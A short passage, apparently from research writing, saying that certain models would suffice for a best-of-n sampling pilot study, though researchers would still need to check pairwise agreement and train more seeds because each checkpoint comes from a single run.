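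These models would be enough for a pilot study with best-of-n sampling. Researchers would still have to check pairwise agreement and train additional seeds, since each checkpoint comes from a single training run.
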